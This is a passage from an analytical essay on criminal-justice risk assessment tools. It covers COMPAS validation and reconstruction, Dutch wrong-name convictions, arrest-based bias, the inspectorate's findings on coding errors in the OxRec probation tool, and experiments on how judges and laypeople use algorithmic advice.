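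Defenders of COMPAS can fairly point out that outsiders have evaluated it, though the results Bradley summarised are mixed. In 2007, reviewers for California's corrections department found no sound evidence that different evaluators would rate the same person consistently, or that the tool predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. They could not recommend using it for individuals. A 2010 study for the same department found COMPAS reliable, and its general reoffending scale met the conventional standard of 0.70, but its violence scale did not. A 2012 New York study found the reoffending scale's accuracy satisfactory. A state can therefore test whether COMPAS works on average even if the weights stay secret.

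Loomis needed to know whether the tool had assessed him correctly, but an AUC of 0.70 does not show which people a tool ranks wrongly. Thompson compared using group data to judge an individual to skipping a defendant's trial because 95% of those who go to trial are found guilty. The comparison overstates the problem, since the judge held a hearing and weighed other facts, but it shows why good average results do not answer an individual's objection.

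Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of nine sentencing tools in which the AUC ranged from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Very few validation studies report calibration, so a judge who reads "high risk" often cannot find out whether that means a 40% or a 70% chance of reoffending.

### Attempts to reconstruct COMPAS

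Researchers have also tried to work out the formula from outside. The method is to collect people's scores along with as many of their inputs as possible, and then look for a rule that reproduces the scores. Northpointe's guide gives them a start, because it publishes the outline of the violence scale:

score = −w₁(current age) − w₂(age at first arrest) + w₃(history of violence) + w₄(vocational and educational problems) + w₅(history of noncompliance)

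The guide does not give the values of the weights. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that studies that tried to reconstruct COMPAS suggest it uses something close to this kind of weighted sum. But in the reconstruction by Rudin and colleagues (2020), the score did not appear to change linearly with age, although the formula implies that it should.

The relationship between age and COMPAS score matters to the larger dispute over whether COMPAS is racially biased. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica analysed about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was far more likely to misjudge black defendants as high risk than white ones. Northpointe disputed this. Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white defendants, so an analyst who assumes the wrong relationship between age and score can mistake part of the effect of age for an effect of race.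 Rudin and colleagues argued that ProPublica had made this mistake when it tested whether the scores depended on race. Their argument does not resolve the dispute over error rates, which can differ between the two groups even if the formula never uses race. But anyone with the formula could have settled the question about age in minutes.

A reconstruction of the COMPAS formula is of little use to a single defendant. Suppose the rebuilt formula matches 95% of known scores and gives a man a 5 where COMPAS gave him an 8. Without the original formula, he cannot tell whether the program miscalculated, staff entered something the researchers could not see, or he is among the 5% for whom the reconstruction is wrong.

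### An error the defence could see

Openness affects who notices when the underlying facts are wrong, though it does not make them correct. Loomis's history includes an example unrelated to COMPAS. At the same hearing, the judge sentenced him in a second case, about the sale of prescription pills, and mistakenly stated that his actions had led to someone's death. Rosenberg recounts that the defence raised the error in a motion after sentencing, the state conceded it, and the court changed the sentence.

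The defence could find this error because the judge had said it aloud. The lawyers would have caught a similar mistake in the data behind a risk score only if it appeared among the listed answers, and even then they could not have shown how much it affected the score.

Some inputs are also harder to verify than a death or a conviction. COMPAS draws on an interview as well as the criminal file, and two interviewers may form different views of how far someone's friends are involved in crime. There may be no record to check either view against, which is why the 2007 California reviewers' doubts about the consistency of ratings matter.

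### Convictions under the wrong name

The Netherlands' national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, reported in its *Verantwoordingsonderzoek* (2025) that the final judgment carried the wrong name in at least 867 criminal cases. The audit describes in detail how errors get into official records and why they stay there. It was not about AI, but it concerned the kind of conviction data that risk assessment tools use.

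Police usually establish a suspect's identity first. The justice ministry's information service, Justid, then assigns the person a number in a national database that police, prosecutors, courts and prisons consult. An officer may mistype a name, or a suspect may show a stolen identity card. Many people in the immigration system can also change details in the register of foreign nationals, and those changes carry over into the criminal justice database. Justid can ask the police to investigate a suspected mix-up, for instance by comparing fingerprints.

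Justid's staff had no rules on whether they could change the name when a mistake came to light only after a judgment was final. Changing it might lead the state to punish someone whom the judgment did not name and who therefore could not appeal, but keeping it might leave an innocent person with the conviction. Staff made such changes for years, until doubts about whether this was legal led Justid to stop in 2017 and put new cases on a waiting list. Meanwhile, the authorities kept carrying out the sentences. Some employees still changed names occasionally because they feared the consequences of leaving them, which is one reason the auditors treated 867 as a minimum.

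In 2023, border police at Schiphol airport arrested a traveller because the system showed a conviction in that person's name. A fingerprint check then found that the judge had convicted somebody else, but the traveller missed a brother's funeral. The judge had noticed the error at the time and had written in the judgment that the name did not belong to the person in court. Nobody transferred that note into the databases, so the people who later relied on the data never saw it.

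The justice ministry (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid) has since sorted the cases. The figures in the table are as of 1 May 2026 and come from the ministry's progress letter to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026).

| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Spelling or entry mistake, or an official change of name | 147 |
| Significant mismatch, no sign of harm to another person | 607 |
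| Significant mismatch, signs of harm to another person | 87 |
| Judgment not final, or case registered twice | 26 |
| Total | 867 |

In 607 of the 867 cases, the largest group, biometric data make it very likely that the authorities dealt with one person who had used more than one name. Officials had examined 273 of those 607 cases and found no sign that the wrong person had been punished. They reached the same conclusion about the 87 more worrying cases, so the total should not be read as 867 innocent people convicted. However, eight of the 87 involved a police alert under the wrong name and one an entry ban, so an innocent person could have faced arrest or been turned away at the border. The auditors labelled 141 of the 867 cases "serious", but the selection used offence codes and some of these cases ended in fines, according to the government's answers to parliamentary questions, published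 by the Tweede Kamer (2025).

When officials compared the criminal justice databases with the police's identity records, they found 1,319 final judgments in cases where someone had changed the identity data at some point. Of these, 292 were already on the list, leaving 1,027 to examine one by one. A comparison with the population and immigration registers produced another 4,529 cases with significant changes. These figures do not provide an error rate. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid considers it almost impossible to establish which of the 4,529 cases are wrong, because no history of the changes is available. Without a log of who changed what and when, an auditor can see that two databases disagree but often cannot tell which one is right.

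### Why nobody corrected the names

People harmed by an error in the data often do not know about it. The Dutch authorities do not notify people when a conviction appears on their record. Someone may find out only when an employer asks for a certificate of good conduct and the state refuses to issue it. The Algemene Rekenkamer reports that the agency that collects fines has seen innocent people give up on clearing their names because the procedure is complex and slow.

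Officials were first warned in 2005, and Justid had been asking the ministry for rules since 2012. A later government audit, *Opvolging van signalen, meldingen en escalaties bij aanpassingen van registraties van tenaamstellingen*, found that nobody had systematically followed up the warnings. The ministry adopted rules in early 2026. Justid can now make corrections for spelling mistakes and official name changes itself, but any change that affects the content or legal effect of a judgment needs a judge.

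When a name changes in the population or immigration register, the criminal justice database still automatically copies the change before anyone has assessed it. This can attach a conviction to the wrong person or remove it from the right one. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid says that experience so far suggests limited harm, and that holding back every update would leave other parts of the system without current information. For now, staff can review and reverse changes afterwards, but the ministry plans to have them check the relevant ones in advance.

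A conviction recorded under the wrong name can make two people's risk scores wrong. Under the PSA's rules, a prior conviction adds a point to the scale for missed court dates, so the person wrongly listed as convicted would score too high and the person who was actually convicted would score too low. The first person might complain if they saw the report, but the second has good reason not to. Errors that lower a score are therefore likely to go uncorrected for longer than errors that raise it.

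One of the Dutch remedies could help human reviewers. Officials now mark doubtful cases in the databases, so anyone who opens one of these records can see that it has an unresolved identity question. Wisconsin's four cautions go into every report with a COMPAS assessment, whereas the Dutch marker appears only on records with a known problem, so it can show reviewers where to look. However, it can flag only errors that somebody already suspects.

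### Rearrest is not the same as reoffending

Even a perfectly accurate arrest record would be an imperfect record of crime. Risk assessment tools claim to predict reoffending, but their developers can only count what the authorities recorded, which is usually a new arrest or conviction. Many offences never lead to an arrest, and police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing. Let r be the share of released people who reoffend, c the share of those whom police catch, and w the share of everyone else whom police arrest anyway. The rearrest rate is then:

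a = rc + (1 − r)w

Suppose that in each of two hypothetical neighbourhoods, 40% of released defendants reoffend and police wrongly arrest 2% of the rest. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and catch half of those who reoffend, but they catch only a quarter in the second. The rearrest rate is then 21.2% in the first and 11.2% in the second, even though defendants reoffend at the same rate in both.

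A tool trained on these arrests would rate people from the first neighbourhood as nearly twice as likely to reoffend. A validation study that also used arrests would seem to confirm this difference. The tool would be perfectly calibrated, because its predictions would match the arrest rates. If equal numbers of people came from each neighbourhood, its AUC for predicting arrests would be about 0.59, which counts as "fair" on the scale that Zottola and colleagues used. Measured against actual reoffending, its AUC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

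A real tool may leave out neighbourhood and still pick up the same difference through past arrests. Loomis's COMPAS form included questions about how often police had arrested him before, and how often he had faced a new charge or arrest while on probation. Someone who lives where police make more arrests will tend to have a longer arrest history when assessed and a higher chance of rearrest afterwards. Past arrests then predict new ones partly because both reflect the same policing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue more broadly that historical criminal justice data carry the biases of the institutions that produced them. The size of the distortion will vary by offence and place, and the invented figures above do not estimate it.

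Counting convictions instead of arrests excludes some of the people whom police arrested wrongly, but it misses more of those who did reoffend, and researchers have to wait longer for results. Records of missed hearings are more reliable because the court sees who turns up, although it may not know that an absent defendant was in another county's jail. An auditor who has only police and court records cannot separate differences in reoffending from differences in policing. That requires other evidence, such as surveys that ask people about offences they have committed or suffered.

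## An official inspection of the Dutch probation algorithm OxRec

Publishing an algorithm's formula protects people only if the software uses that formula. Dutch probation staff began using the risk assessment tool OxRec in 2018. Anyone could look up its formula in a scientific journal, but for about seven years the staff's software calculated something different. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, which supervises the Dutch justice and security services, discovered this in 2025 and published its findings on 12 February 2026 in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*. This was the Inspectie's first investigation of algorithms.

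Three probation organisations advise Dutch prosecutors and courts about suspects and convicted people. A probation worker looks into the client's housing, finances, addictions and other circumstances, estimates the risk of reoffending and suggests conditions that might reduce it, such as treatment or a ban on visiting certain places. The worker has to fill in OxRec each time. In 2023 and 2024, staff used it more than 43,500 times a year.

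The probation service's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, states that the client, the prosecutor and the judge all receive the result in an appendix to the advice. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) states that probation advice influences decisions on pretrial detention and sentences. The inspectors found 97 published rulings that mention an OxRec estimate. Dutch courts publish only some of their rulings, so the full number is probably higher.

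### From thirteen answers to a risk category

OxRec asks for thirteen facts about a person: sex, age, time in detention, whether the current offence was violent, whether an earlier one was, marital status, education, work, income, neighbourhood, alcohol abuse, drug abuse and psychological problems. Researchers at the University of Oxford estimated a weight for each answer with Cox regression, a statistical method for data on how long it takes before something happens. The software adds up the weights to get a total, L. In a standard model of this type, the chance of reoffending within a given period is then:

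p = 1 − s^exp(L)

Here s is the share of people with a total of zero who do not reoffend in that period. A positive weight raises the risk and a negative weight lowers it. In the calculation for violent reoffending, drug abuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364.

The worker sees four percentages, which give the risk of any reoffending and of violent reoffending within one year and within two. The tool also puts the two-year figures into categories. For any reoffending, a risk below 30% is low, 30% to 50% is medium and anything above that is high. For violent reoffending, the limits are 10% and 30%.

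### How the inspectors worked

The investigation ran from January to October 2025. The inspectors read scientific studies, policy documents and training material, examined the source code and its version history, and asked for figures on how often staff agreed with the tool. They interviewed five probation workers who used it. They also spoke to directors, trainers, IT staff and privacy officers, to the Dutch data protection authority and human rights institute, and to Gijs van Dijck, a professor who had criticised OxRec in 2020.

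The evidence is strongest on the software, because the inspectors could confirm a mistake by reading the code, without a sample of clients. Five interviews can show that some workers rely on the tool in a certain way, but not how many do. The inspectors did not investigate how the scores affected the probation service's advice, or how prosecutors and judges used that advice.

### Three mistakes in the code

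OxRec has one formula for people in detention and another for people who are not, but the probation service's software had swapped them. As a result, the risk estimates were too high for people outside detention and too low for people in detention.

The software also treated anyone who had spent less than six months in detention as not detained. This mistake alone would have given those people the wrong formula, but because of the swap, they received the correct one, the formula for detained people.

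Correcting only the swap would have made OxRec start using the wrong formula for people with short detentions. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the government's response to the inspection, the probation service repaired the swap in autumn 2025. The service had made a few changes by then, but the ministry did not say whether any of them dealt with short detentions.

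The third mistake was a wrong weight in the calculation for general reoffending. Drug abuse should add 0.571 to the total, but the software added 0.512. In the standard model above, a drug user whose correct risk was 50% would get about 48%, which would move that person from the edge of the high category into the medium one.

The inspectors learned from the version history, code and design documents that all three mistakes had been there since 2018. They found no coding mistakes in three other tools that the service uses for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Those tools add up whole points, and staff can see the points for each question.

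### How many categories changed

To measure the effect, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid created a dataset with every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million. For each combination, the inspectors calculated the risk both as the developers intended and as the probation service's software computed it. The two results never matched exactly, although some differences rounded to zero.

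For general reoffending, the software understated the risk in 75% of the combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and overstated it in the rest, by an average of 6.2 points. Some errors exceeded 15 points. Errors for violent reoffending were much smaller, averaging about one point in either direction, because the two formulas that the software had swapped differ less for violence.

Many of these errors left the risk category unchanged, as the inspectors' results show:

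| Category from the software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The inspectors' appendix gives a fictional result with a 36% risk of general reoffending within two years, which counts as medium. If the client was never in detention and the software overstated his risk by the average amount, the intended figure would be 29.8%, and the judge should have read "low" instead of "medium".

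If the same 36% belonged to someone who had spent a year in detention, and it was too low by the average 4.9 points, the intended figure would be 40.9%, which is still medium. With the same error, a score of 46% would be rated medium when the intended figure, 50.9%, is high. The violence category would probably have stayed the same for both clients, because a one-point error does not move 7% past the 10% limit.

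### Whether 21% of real cases were wrong

Together, the two kinds of wrong category for general reoffending make up about 21% of the combinations. The share of clients affected could differ, because the inspectors' appendix describes no adjustment for how often each combination occurs in practice, so a rare combination seems to count as much as a common one.

In a dataset that contains each combination once, half of the invented people abuse drugs and half have a severe mental illness, which the Dutch software ignored. Three of the four possible answers about time in detention are six months or longer. These features all made the software understate the risk. The probation service also advises on many suspects who have not been convicted, and the software would overstate the risk more often in a caseload with more people outside detention.

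The published figures allow a rough test of how much this could matter. Categories were too low in 14.4% of all combinations, or about 19% of those with an understated risk, and too high in 6.7%, or about 27% of those with an overstated risk. If the 19% and 27% rates also held in practice, but only half of real clients had an understated risk, about 23% of categories would be wrong: 13% too high and 10% too low. The estimate that roughly a fifth of categories changed may therefore be about right, but the claim that most of the wrong categories were too low depends heavily on who the clients were.

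The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid attributed the 21% to the implementation defects, but correcting the code alone would not remove all of it, because the simulation compared the software with the developers' full formula. That formula includes migration background and severe mental illness, which the Dutch version leaves out. The service had good reason to leave out migration background, since using it would have meant treating people differently because of their ethnicity.

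The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), gave a higher figure, with a wrong risk estimate in approximately a quarter of advice. The inspectors may have rounded 21% up, or counted people for whom at least one of the two categories was wrong. That second share must lie between 21% and 27%, depending on how often both were wrong for the same person. Either way, "advice" is the wrong unit, because the simulation tested combinations of answers, not the advice probation workers wrote.

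The simulation did not compare OxRec's scores with what real people later did. DutchNews.nl reported in *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", which could wrongly suggest that OxRec correctly predicted who would reoffend in the other 80% of cases.

### Swedish prisoners and Dutch suspects

OxRec's training data would have been a problem even without the coding mistakes. The Oxford researchers estimated its weights from data on 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Dutch probation workers apply those weights to people who have never been in prison, including suspects who have not been convicted.

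Before introducing OxRec, the probation service asked the developers to validate it on 15,401 people in the Netherlands from 2011 and 2012. Drug use and violent offences were more common in this group than among the Swedish prisoners, but the group reoffended less, so OxRec considerably overestimated their risk. The developers lowered everyone's result by the same factor, which corrected the average but kept the Swedish weights. If drug use, for example, predicts reoffending less strongly among Dutch suspects than among Swedish prisoners, a uniform reduction cannot correct its weight.

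OxRec's AUC fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68 in the Netherlands. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid calls the first figure "reasonable" and the second "limited", using a scale from diagnostic medicine. On the scale that Zottola and colleagues used for the PSA in Pennington County, the two figures would be "excellent" and "good". OxRec clearly ranked people less accurately in the Netherlands than in Sweden, but whether it was accurate enough depends on the standard a court adopts.

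Dutch staff also define eleven of the thirteen facts differently from the Swedish researchers. In the original study, a person counted as having a job if they did at least four hours of paid work a month. In the Netherlands, volunteering and looking after one's children also count. A client who cares for children full time therefore gets the weight that the researchers estimated for people with paid work. According to the validation study, the Dutch definitions may have contributed to the lower AUC.

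The Dutch validation data contained no information about severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so the developers set the answer to "no" for everyone. The probation service then kept that answer when it assessed individual clients. Since severe mental illness raises the predicted risk in the original formula, OxRec understates the risk of everyone who has such a condition.

A probation worker who knows that a client has a psychosis could raise their own risk estimate to compensate, but only if they also know that OxRec ignores psychosis. The form asks about psychological problems, so a worker could easily assume that the score already covers psychosis.

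For migration background, the developers instead gave every client 30.75% of the weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had such a background. The inspectors argue that dropping a fact from such a formula properly requires estimating all the other weights again, since each weight depends on what else is in the model. The service could have done this with the Dutch validation data, or later with the data it had collected since 2018.

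### Neighbourhood and income

Van Dijck argued in 2020 that even without a question about migration background, the neighbourhood score could be a proxy for ethnicity, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The probation service replied that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity. The minister responsible at the time maintained that the neighbourhood score measured socioeconomic status. Neither explained why a measure of socioeconomic status could not also be a proxy for ethnicity.

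The probation service's reply, co-written by Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, defended the neighbourhood score partly by arguing that it changed the predicted risk by only 0 to 2% on average. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid used this figure against the tool. Under the Dutch human rights institute's standards, an organisation that uses a likely proxy for race or nationality must show that the proxy substantially improves the predictions, which a factor with a minimal effect is unlikely to do. The institute lists both neighbourhood and income as likely proxies, and nobody had tested how well OxRec would work without them.

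The inspectors concluded that using these two facts was prohibited as things stood. They did not measure whether clients with a migration background received higher scores than similar clients without one. In *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Coenradie and Van Bruggen, 2026), a written exchange with an MP, state secretary Claudia van Bruggen responded more cautiously for the government, saying that strict conditions could justify using both facts. She agreed that ignoring facts associated with reoffending could make an estimate less realistic, and said that the probation service would remove them only if they led to unjustified distinctions.

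### How probation workers used the score

The probation service describes OxRec as a "mirror" for the worker's own judgment. Workers often never learn whether their clients reoffend, so they cannot easily check the accuracy of their estimates. The service hoped that a comparison with a statistical tool would correct gut feelings, but the score that staff used for this comparison contained coding errors.

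After the worker gathered information about the client and filled in OxRec, the software displayed the result and immediately asked for a final judgment. The inspectors saw a risk that this order would anchor workers to the score. Workers could depart from the score, but they had to give reasons, and the software automatically copied both the percentage and the category into the report.

The training encouraged staff to trust the result. A podcast from the service's academy told them that their own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that when OxRec rated a client as low risk and the worker considered the client medium risk, the worker could check whether the percentage was one or two points short of the medium category and adjust their professional judgment accordingly. But a difference of one or two points is much smaller than the average software error for general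 reoffending, which was 4.9 or 6.2 points, depending on its direction.

Some of the five workers told the inspectors that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment, that it left them with less to think through and justify, and that it could settle doubtful cases. Others stressed that they still had to justify the estimate in full and could depart from the tool. A 2021 study by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the client's criminal history had the most influence on the final judgment of general risk, though the university did not consider the score decisive. For violent reoffending, OxRec was the most important factor.

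Workers' final judgments matched OxRec in 78% of cases. Like any override rate, this figure does not measure how often they caught the tool's errors. If 21% of categories were wrong and workers disagreed with the tool at random, they would have accepted a wrong category in about 16% of all cases. At the same agreement rate, they could have caught nearly every error if they had disagreed mainly where the tool was wrong. The inspectors also point out that nobody can tell what the workers would have concluded without the score.

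In a news story that appears in Waarmaarraar's *Kans op herhaling criminelen jarenlang verkeerd berekend door reclassering*, Arjen Schmidt of the inspectorate estimated that staff trusted the outcome too much. The inspectorate's report identifies only a risk of automation bias, which 78% agreement and five interviews support better.

The labels may also have caused confusion. In STATIC-99R, one of the tools for sexual offences, "high" starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending, while in OxRec it starts at 50% for general reoffending. Staff who assess a man with both tools see no percentage for STATIC-99R, so they may not realise that "high" refers to very different chances.

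### Why nobody noticed for seven years

The inspectors concluded that the probation service was transparent about its use of risk assessment tools. It stated in each report that it had used OxRec and gave the result, and the developers had published the formula with all its weights. The mistakes affected practically every score, so anyone who had entered one client's thirteen answers into that formula would very likely have got a different percentage from the one in the report. A few such recalculations would probably have shown that something was wrong.

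People who received a score had little reason to try this. The software did not show workers the weights, so they could not see which answers had raised a score. A judge or defence lawyer would have had to find the study, obtain the thirteen answers and work through the formula. The scores also looked normal, and there were few correct ones to compare them with.

A single client's later behaviour could not have exposed the error either. That would have required a new validation, which the probation service had not carried out since introducing the tool. The developers calculated the AUC of 0.68 before the tool went into use, so it does not measure how well the faulty software's scores predicted reoffending.

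No one in particular was responsible for checking OxRec. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that knowledge of the algorithms was scattered across the three organisations, that staff advised on maintenance as questions arose, and that the software tests were insufficient to detect the mistakes. The service had not carried out a mandatory privacy assessment of the tools, and it disagreed with the inspectors about whether OxRec legally counts as AI. Van Dijck's article had drawn attention to the tool in 2020, but the debate that followed was about which facts it should use, and nobody seems to have checked then whether the software calculated the result correctly.

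### The suspension and the government's reply

The inspectors told the boards of the three organisations about their first findings in July 2025. They considered it logical to repair all the defects as soon as possible, or to suspend the tool if that took too long. The probation service warned that a suspension would seriously disrupt its work, and it kept using OxRec until the report came out on 12 February 2026. At the usual rate, staff would have filled it in about 25,000 times in those seven months, though the worst mistake was gone for the last part of that period.

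When an MP asked why the service had not stopped earlier, Van Bruggen (2026) answered in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* that the change affected the daily work of many staff and that new working arrangements had taken time to prepare. During the suspension, probation workers still estimate the risk of reoffending, using their own structured assessment with safeguards such as review by a colleague. This is close to the unaided judgment that was compared in the training to tossing a coin, although the structure and the review should make it better than that.

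The government cannot say how many people the errors affected. Van Bruggen explained that probation advice always rests on human judgment, which cannot be reconstructed afterwards. The service therefore cannot establish whether workers would have given different advice, let alone whether judges would have decided differently. When the MP in the other exchange asked whether there were known cases of people who had demonstrably received a harsher punishment because of an algorithm, Van Bruggen answered no. Since the government also considers the effects impossible to trace, her answer is not evidence that there were no such cases.

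Her argument is sound for an individual piece of advice, but the probation service could still identify the cases where the score is most likely to have changed the advice. The inspectors suggested that the service could have used its data since 2018 to estimate new weights, which implies that it kept many of the clients' answers. It could enter these into the correct formula, find the clients whose category changes, and select those for whom the worker's final judgment matched the wrong category. Lawyers could review those files first, although a match would not prove that the score had changed the advice. The method would miss errors involving severe mental illness, because OxRec never asked about it.

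DutchNews.nl reported that Jessica Westerik, a director of the largest probation organisation, told Dutch television she could not rule out early releases or longer sentences because of the system, but thought the likelihood very low. She gave no figures. Speaking for all three organisations in ANP's *Reclassering pauzeert gebruik algoritme na kritiek Inspectie J&V*, she called the conclusions confronting and valuable. The Dutch judiciary's council emphasised in ANP's *Slachtofferhulp over kritiek op reclassering* that judges consider all the facts and circumstances, and that probation advice is only one of them. A wrong category is therefore less likely to have decided a sentence by itself, but it could still have had an effect in close cases, where some workers said that OxRec could tip their own judgment.

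The probation service wants to bring OxRec back. It has promised to verify the whole software implementation first and to investigate whether the tool discriminates. The Algorithm Register listed OxRec as "in development" in February 2026. According to its entry, the service is also repeating the Dutch validation. The entry also claims "always meaningful human intervention" when staff use OxRec, which the inspectors had doubted. Van Bruggen expected to update parliament in autumn 2026, but the government does not appear to have published that update by early October.

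## Experiments on people who receive algorithmic advice

The Dutch inspectors could not tell what probation workers would have concluded without OxRec, because the workers always saw its score. Researchers can answer that question with an experiment in which they randomly choose who receives the advice, or in which cases. If they also know which advice is wrong, they can measure how often people catch the errors. The experiments that do this have used laypeople or students instead of judges.

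### Laypeople who predict reoffending

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) asked participants to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, showed them a computer program's prediction for the same defendant, and then asked them to predict again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases.

Participants rarely changed their decisions, partly because those who already agreed with the program had nothing to change. If they had agreed with it at first in 65% of cases (an invented figure), they would have given way in a fifth of the disagreements. The researchers had also told them that the program was right 68% of the time, which probably made them more cautious, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024).

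Green and Chen (2019) compared people who received an algorithm's risk predictions with people who did not. The advice made participants' predictions more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm's own. It reduced false positives for both black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. According to Agudo and colleagues, participants in this study followed the algorithm more readily when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Even an algorithm with equal error rates across groups could therefore lead to unequal decisions, because people choose when to follow it.

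These studies provide little evidence about how judges behave. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that participants in such experiments see a short description containing only relevant facts. The experiments leave out the extra information and distractions of a real hearing. Participants also only make predictions, whereas a judge may have to weigh punishment and deterrence too. An online session can't show how someone treats a score after 200 uneventful hearings. Agudo and colleagues cite other work by Green and Chen in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike, but the experimental task still differs from a judge's.

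### Judging before or after the advice

Agudo and colleagues gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases each. Every case had seven witness statements, which all pointed to guilt or all to innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and was deliberately wrong in the third, where it contradicted them. The researchers varied whether participants gave their judgment before or after seeing the rating.

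One group saw the AI rating first and had to confirm or modify it, as staff do with RisCanvi, a risk tool in Catalan prisons. They then gave their own judgment. The other group gave their own judgment first and saw the rating afterwards. Participants could rate the probability of guilt as high, medium or low.

| Share of participants who were right | Judged first | Saw the AI rating first |
|---|---|---|
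| Own judgment, wrong AI rating | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Own judgment, both cases with a right AI rating | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| Confirming or modifying a wrong AI rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The first two rows compare people who had not yet seen the rating with people who had, and show that wrong advice lowered accuracy about as much as right advice raised it. Only the last row tests whether judging first protects the decision people make once they have seen the rating, and that difference was small enough to be due to chance. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the wrong rating and 32 afterwards. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from judging first.

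Of the 150 participants, 25 accepted the wrong rating, 58 gave the right answer, and 67 chose "medium", so this last group neither accepted the rating nor trusted the statements. An official who counted overrides would wrongly conclude that 125 participants had caught the error.

In a second experiment with 260 people, Agudo and colleagues removed the more ambiguous statements and used nine cases, three of them with wrong ratings. When the evidence pointed to innocence and the AI rating to guilt, people who had already seen the rating put the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 for people who had not seen it. The wrong rating affected judgments even in cases designed to be obvious, though most people would still read 28 as "probably innocent".

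Other experiments give more support to making a judgment before seeing the advice. In one by Green and Chen, people predicted most accurately when they made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. When the AI's advice was wrong, those who had answered before seeing it did better and followed it less. Asking a judge for a provisional view first takes little effort and may help, but in the experiment closest to a court's procedure, it did not clearly improve the final decision.

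### The Public Safety Assessment trial in Dane County

The main evidence on working judges comes from a field trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. Researchers had tested bail guidelines in Manhattan and Philadelphia decades earlier, but *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the Dane County trial as the first known real-world randomised test of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

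At a first hearing in Dane County, the judge either sets cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to get out of jail, or releases the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. A local formula combines the PSA's three scores with considerations such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misconduct, and recommends one of the two options. The researchers had this recommendation for every case, but judges received the PSA only in randomly selected cases, so they handled some cases with it and some without.

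In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The judge had the PSA for 948 of them and not for the other 943. The percentages below come from their case counts.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail set when the recommendation was cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
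| Cash bail set when the recommendation was a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail set overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges who never saw the PSA's recommendation still matched it in about 70% of cases. Judges who saw it matched it in 75.5% of cases, according to the case counts, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report this rate as 70%. The difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) is a better measure of the PSA's influence than the overall agreement rate. Most of the agreement would have happened anyway, because judges' decisions and the formula both depend on facts such as a long criminal record. The 78% agreement between Dutch probation workers and OxRec may likewise include cases in which they would have agreed without seeing its result.

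The PSA led judges to impose cash bail more often on people for whom it recommended cash bail and less often on others, and the overall rate hardly changed. A court that monitored only the overall rate would have concluded that the PSA had no effect.

### How the trial counted wrong decisions

Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong in two situations. In a false negative, the judge granted a signature bond and the defendant then missed court or was arrested again. In a false positive, the judge set cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. They combined the two into one measure:

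R = FN + ℓ × FP

FN and FP are the shares of all cases with each kind of error, and ℓ is how bad a needless cash bail is compared with a mistaken release. If the two are equally bad, ℓ is 1 and R is the error rate.

Nobody can count the false positives directly because of the selective label problem: those defendants never received a signature bond. Randomisation solves this for the comparison between judges with and without the PSA. Chance made the two groups of defendants alike, so both should contain about the same share of people who would do well on a signature bond. If judges with the PSA release fewer of those people, they must be setting cash bail for more of them:

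FP with PSA − FP without PSA = TN without PSA − TN with PSA

TN is the share of cases in which the judge granted a signature bond and the defendant did well, which the court can observe.

In an invented example with 1,000 cases in each group, judges without the PSA grant signature bonds to 560 people who then appear in court and 190 who do not. Judges with the PSA grant them to 540 who appear and 175 who do not. The PSA therefore prevents 15 mistaken releases but causes 20 needless cash bails, a net increase of five errors. If a needless cash bail is half as bad as a mistaken release, the PSA reduces the total harm from errors, because 20 × 0.5 is less than 15.

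In the real trial, the PSA did not significantly change the error rate, but it may still have changed decisions. If it only ever moved judges towards the recommendation, it altered about 56 decisions in every 1,000, and the good and bad changes roughly cancelled out.

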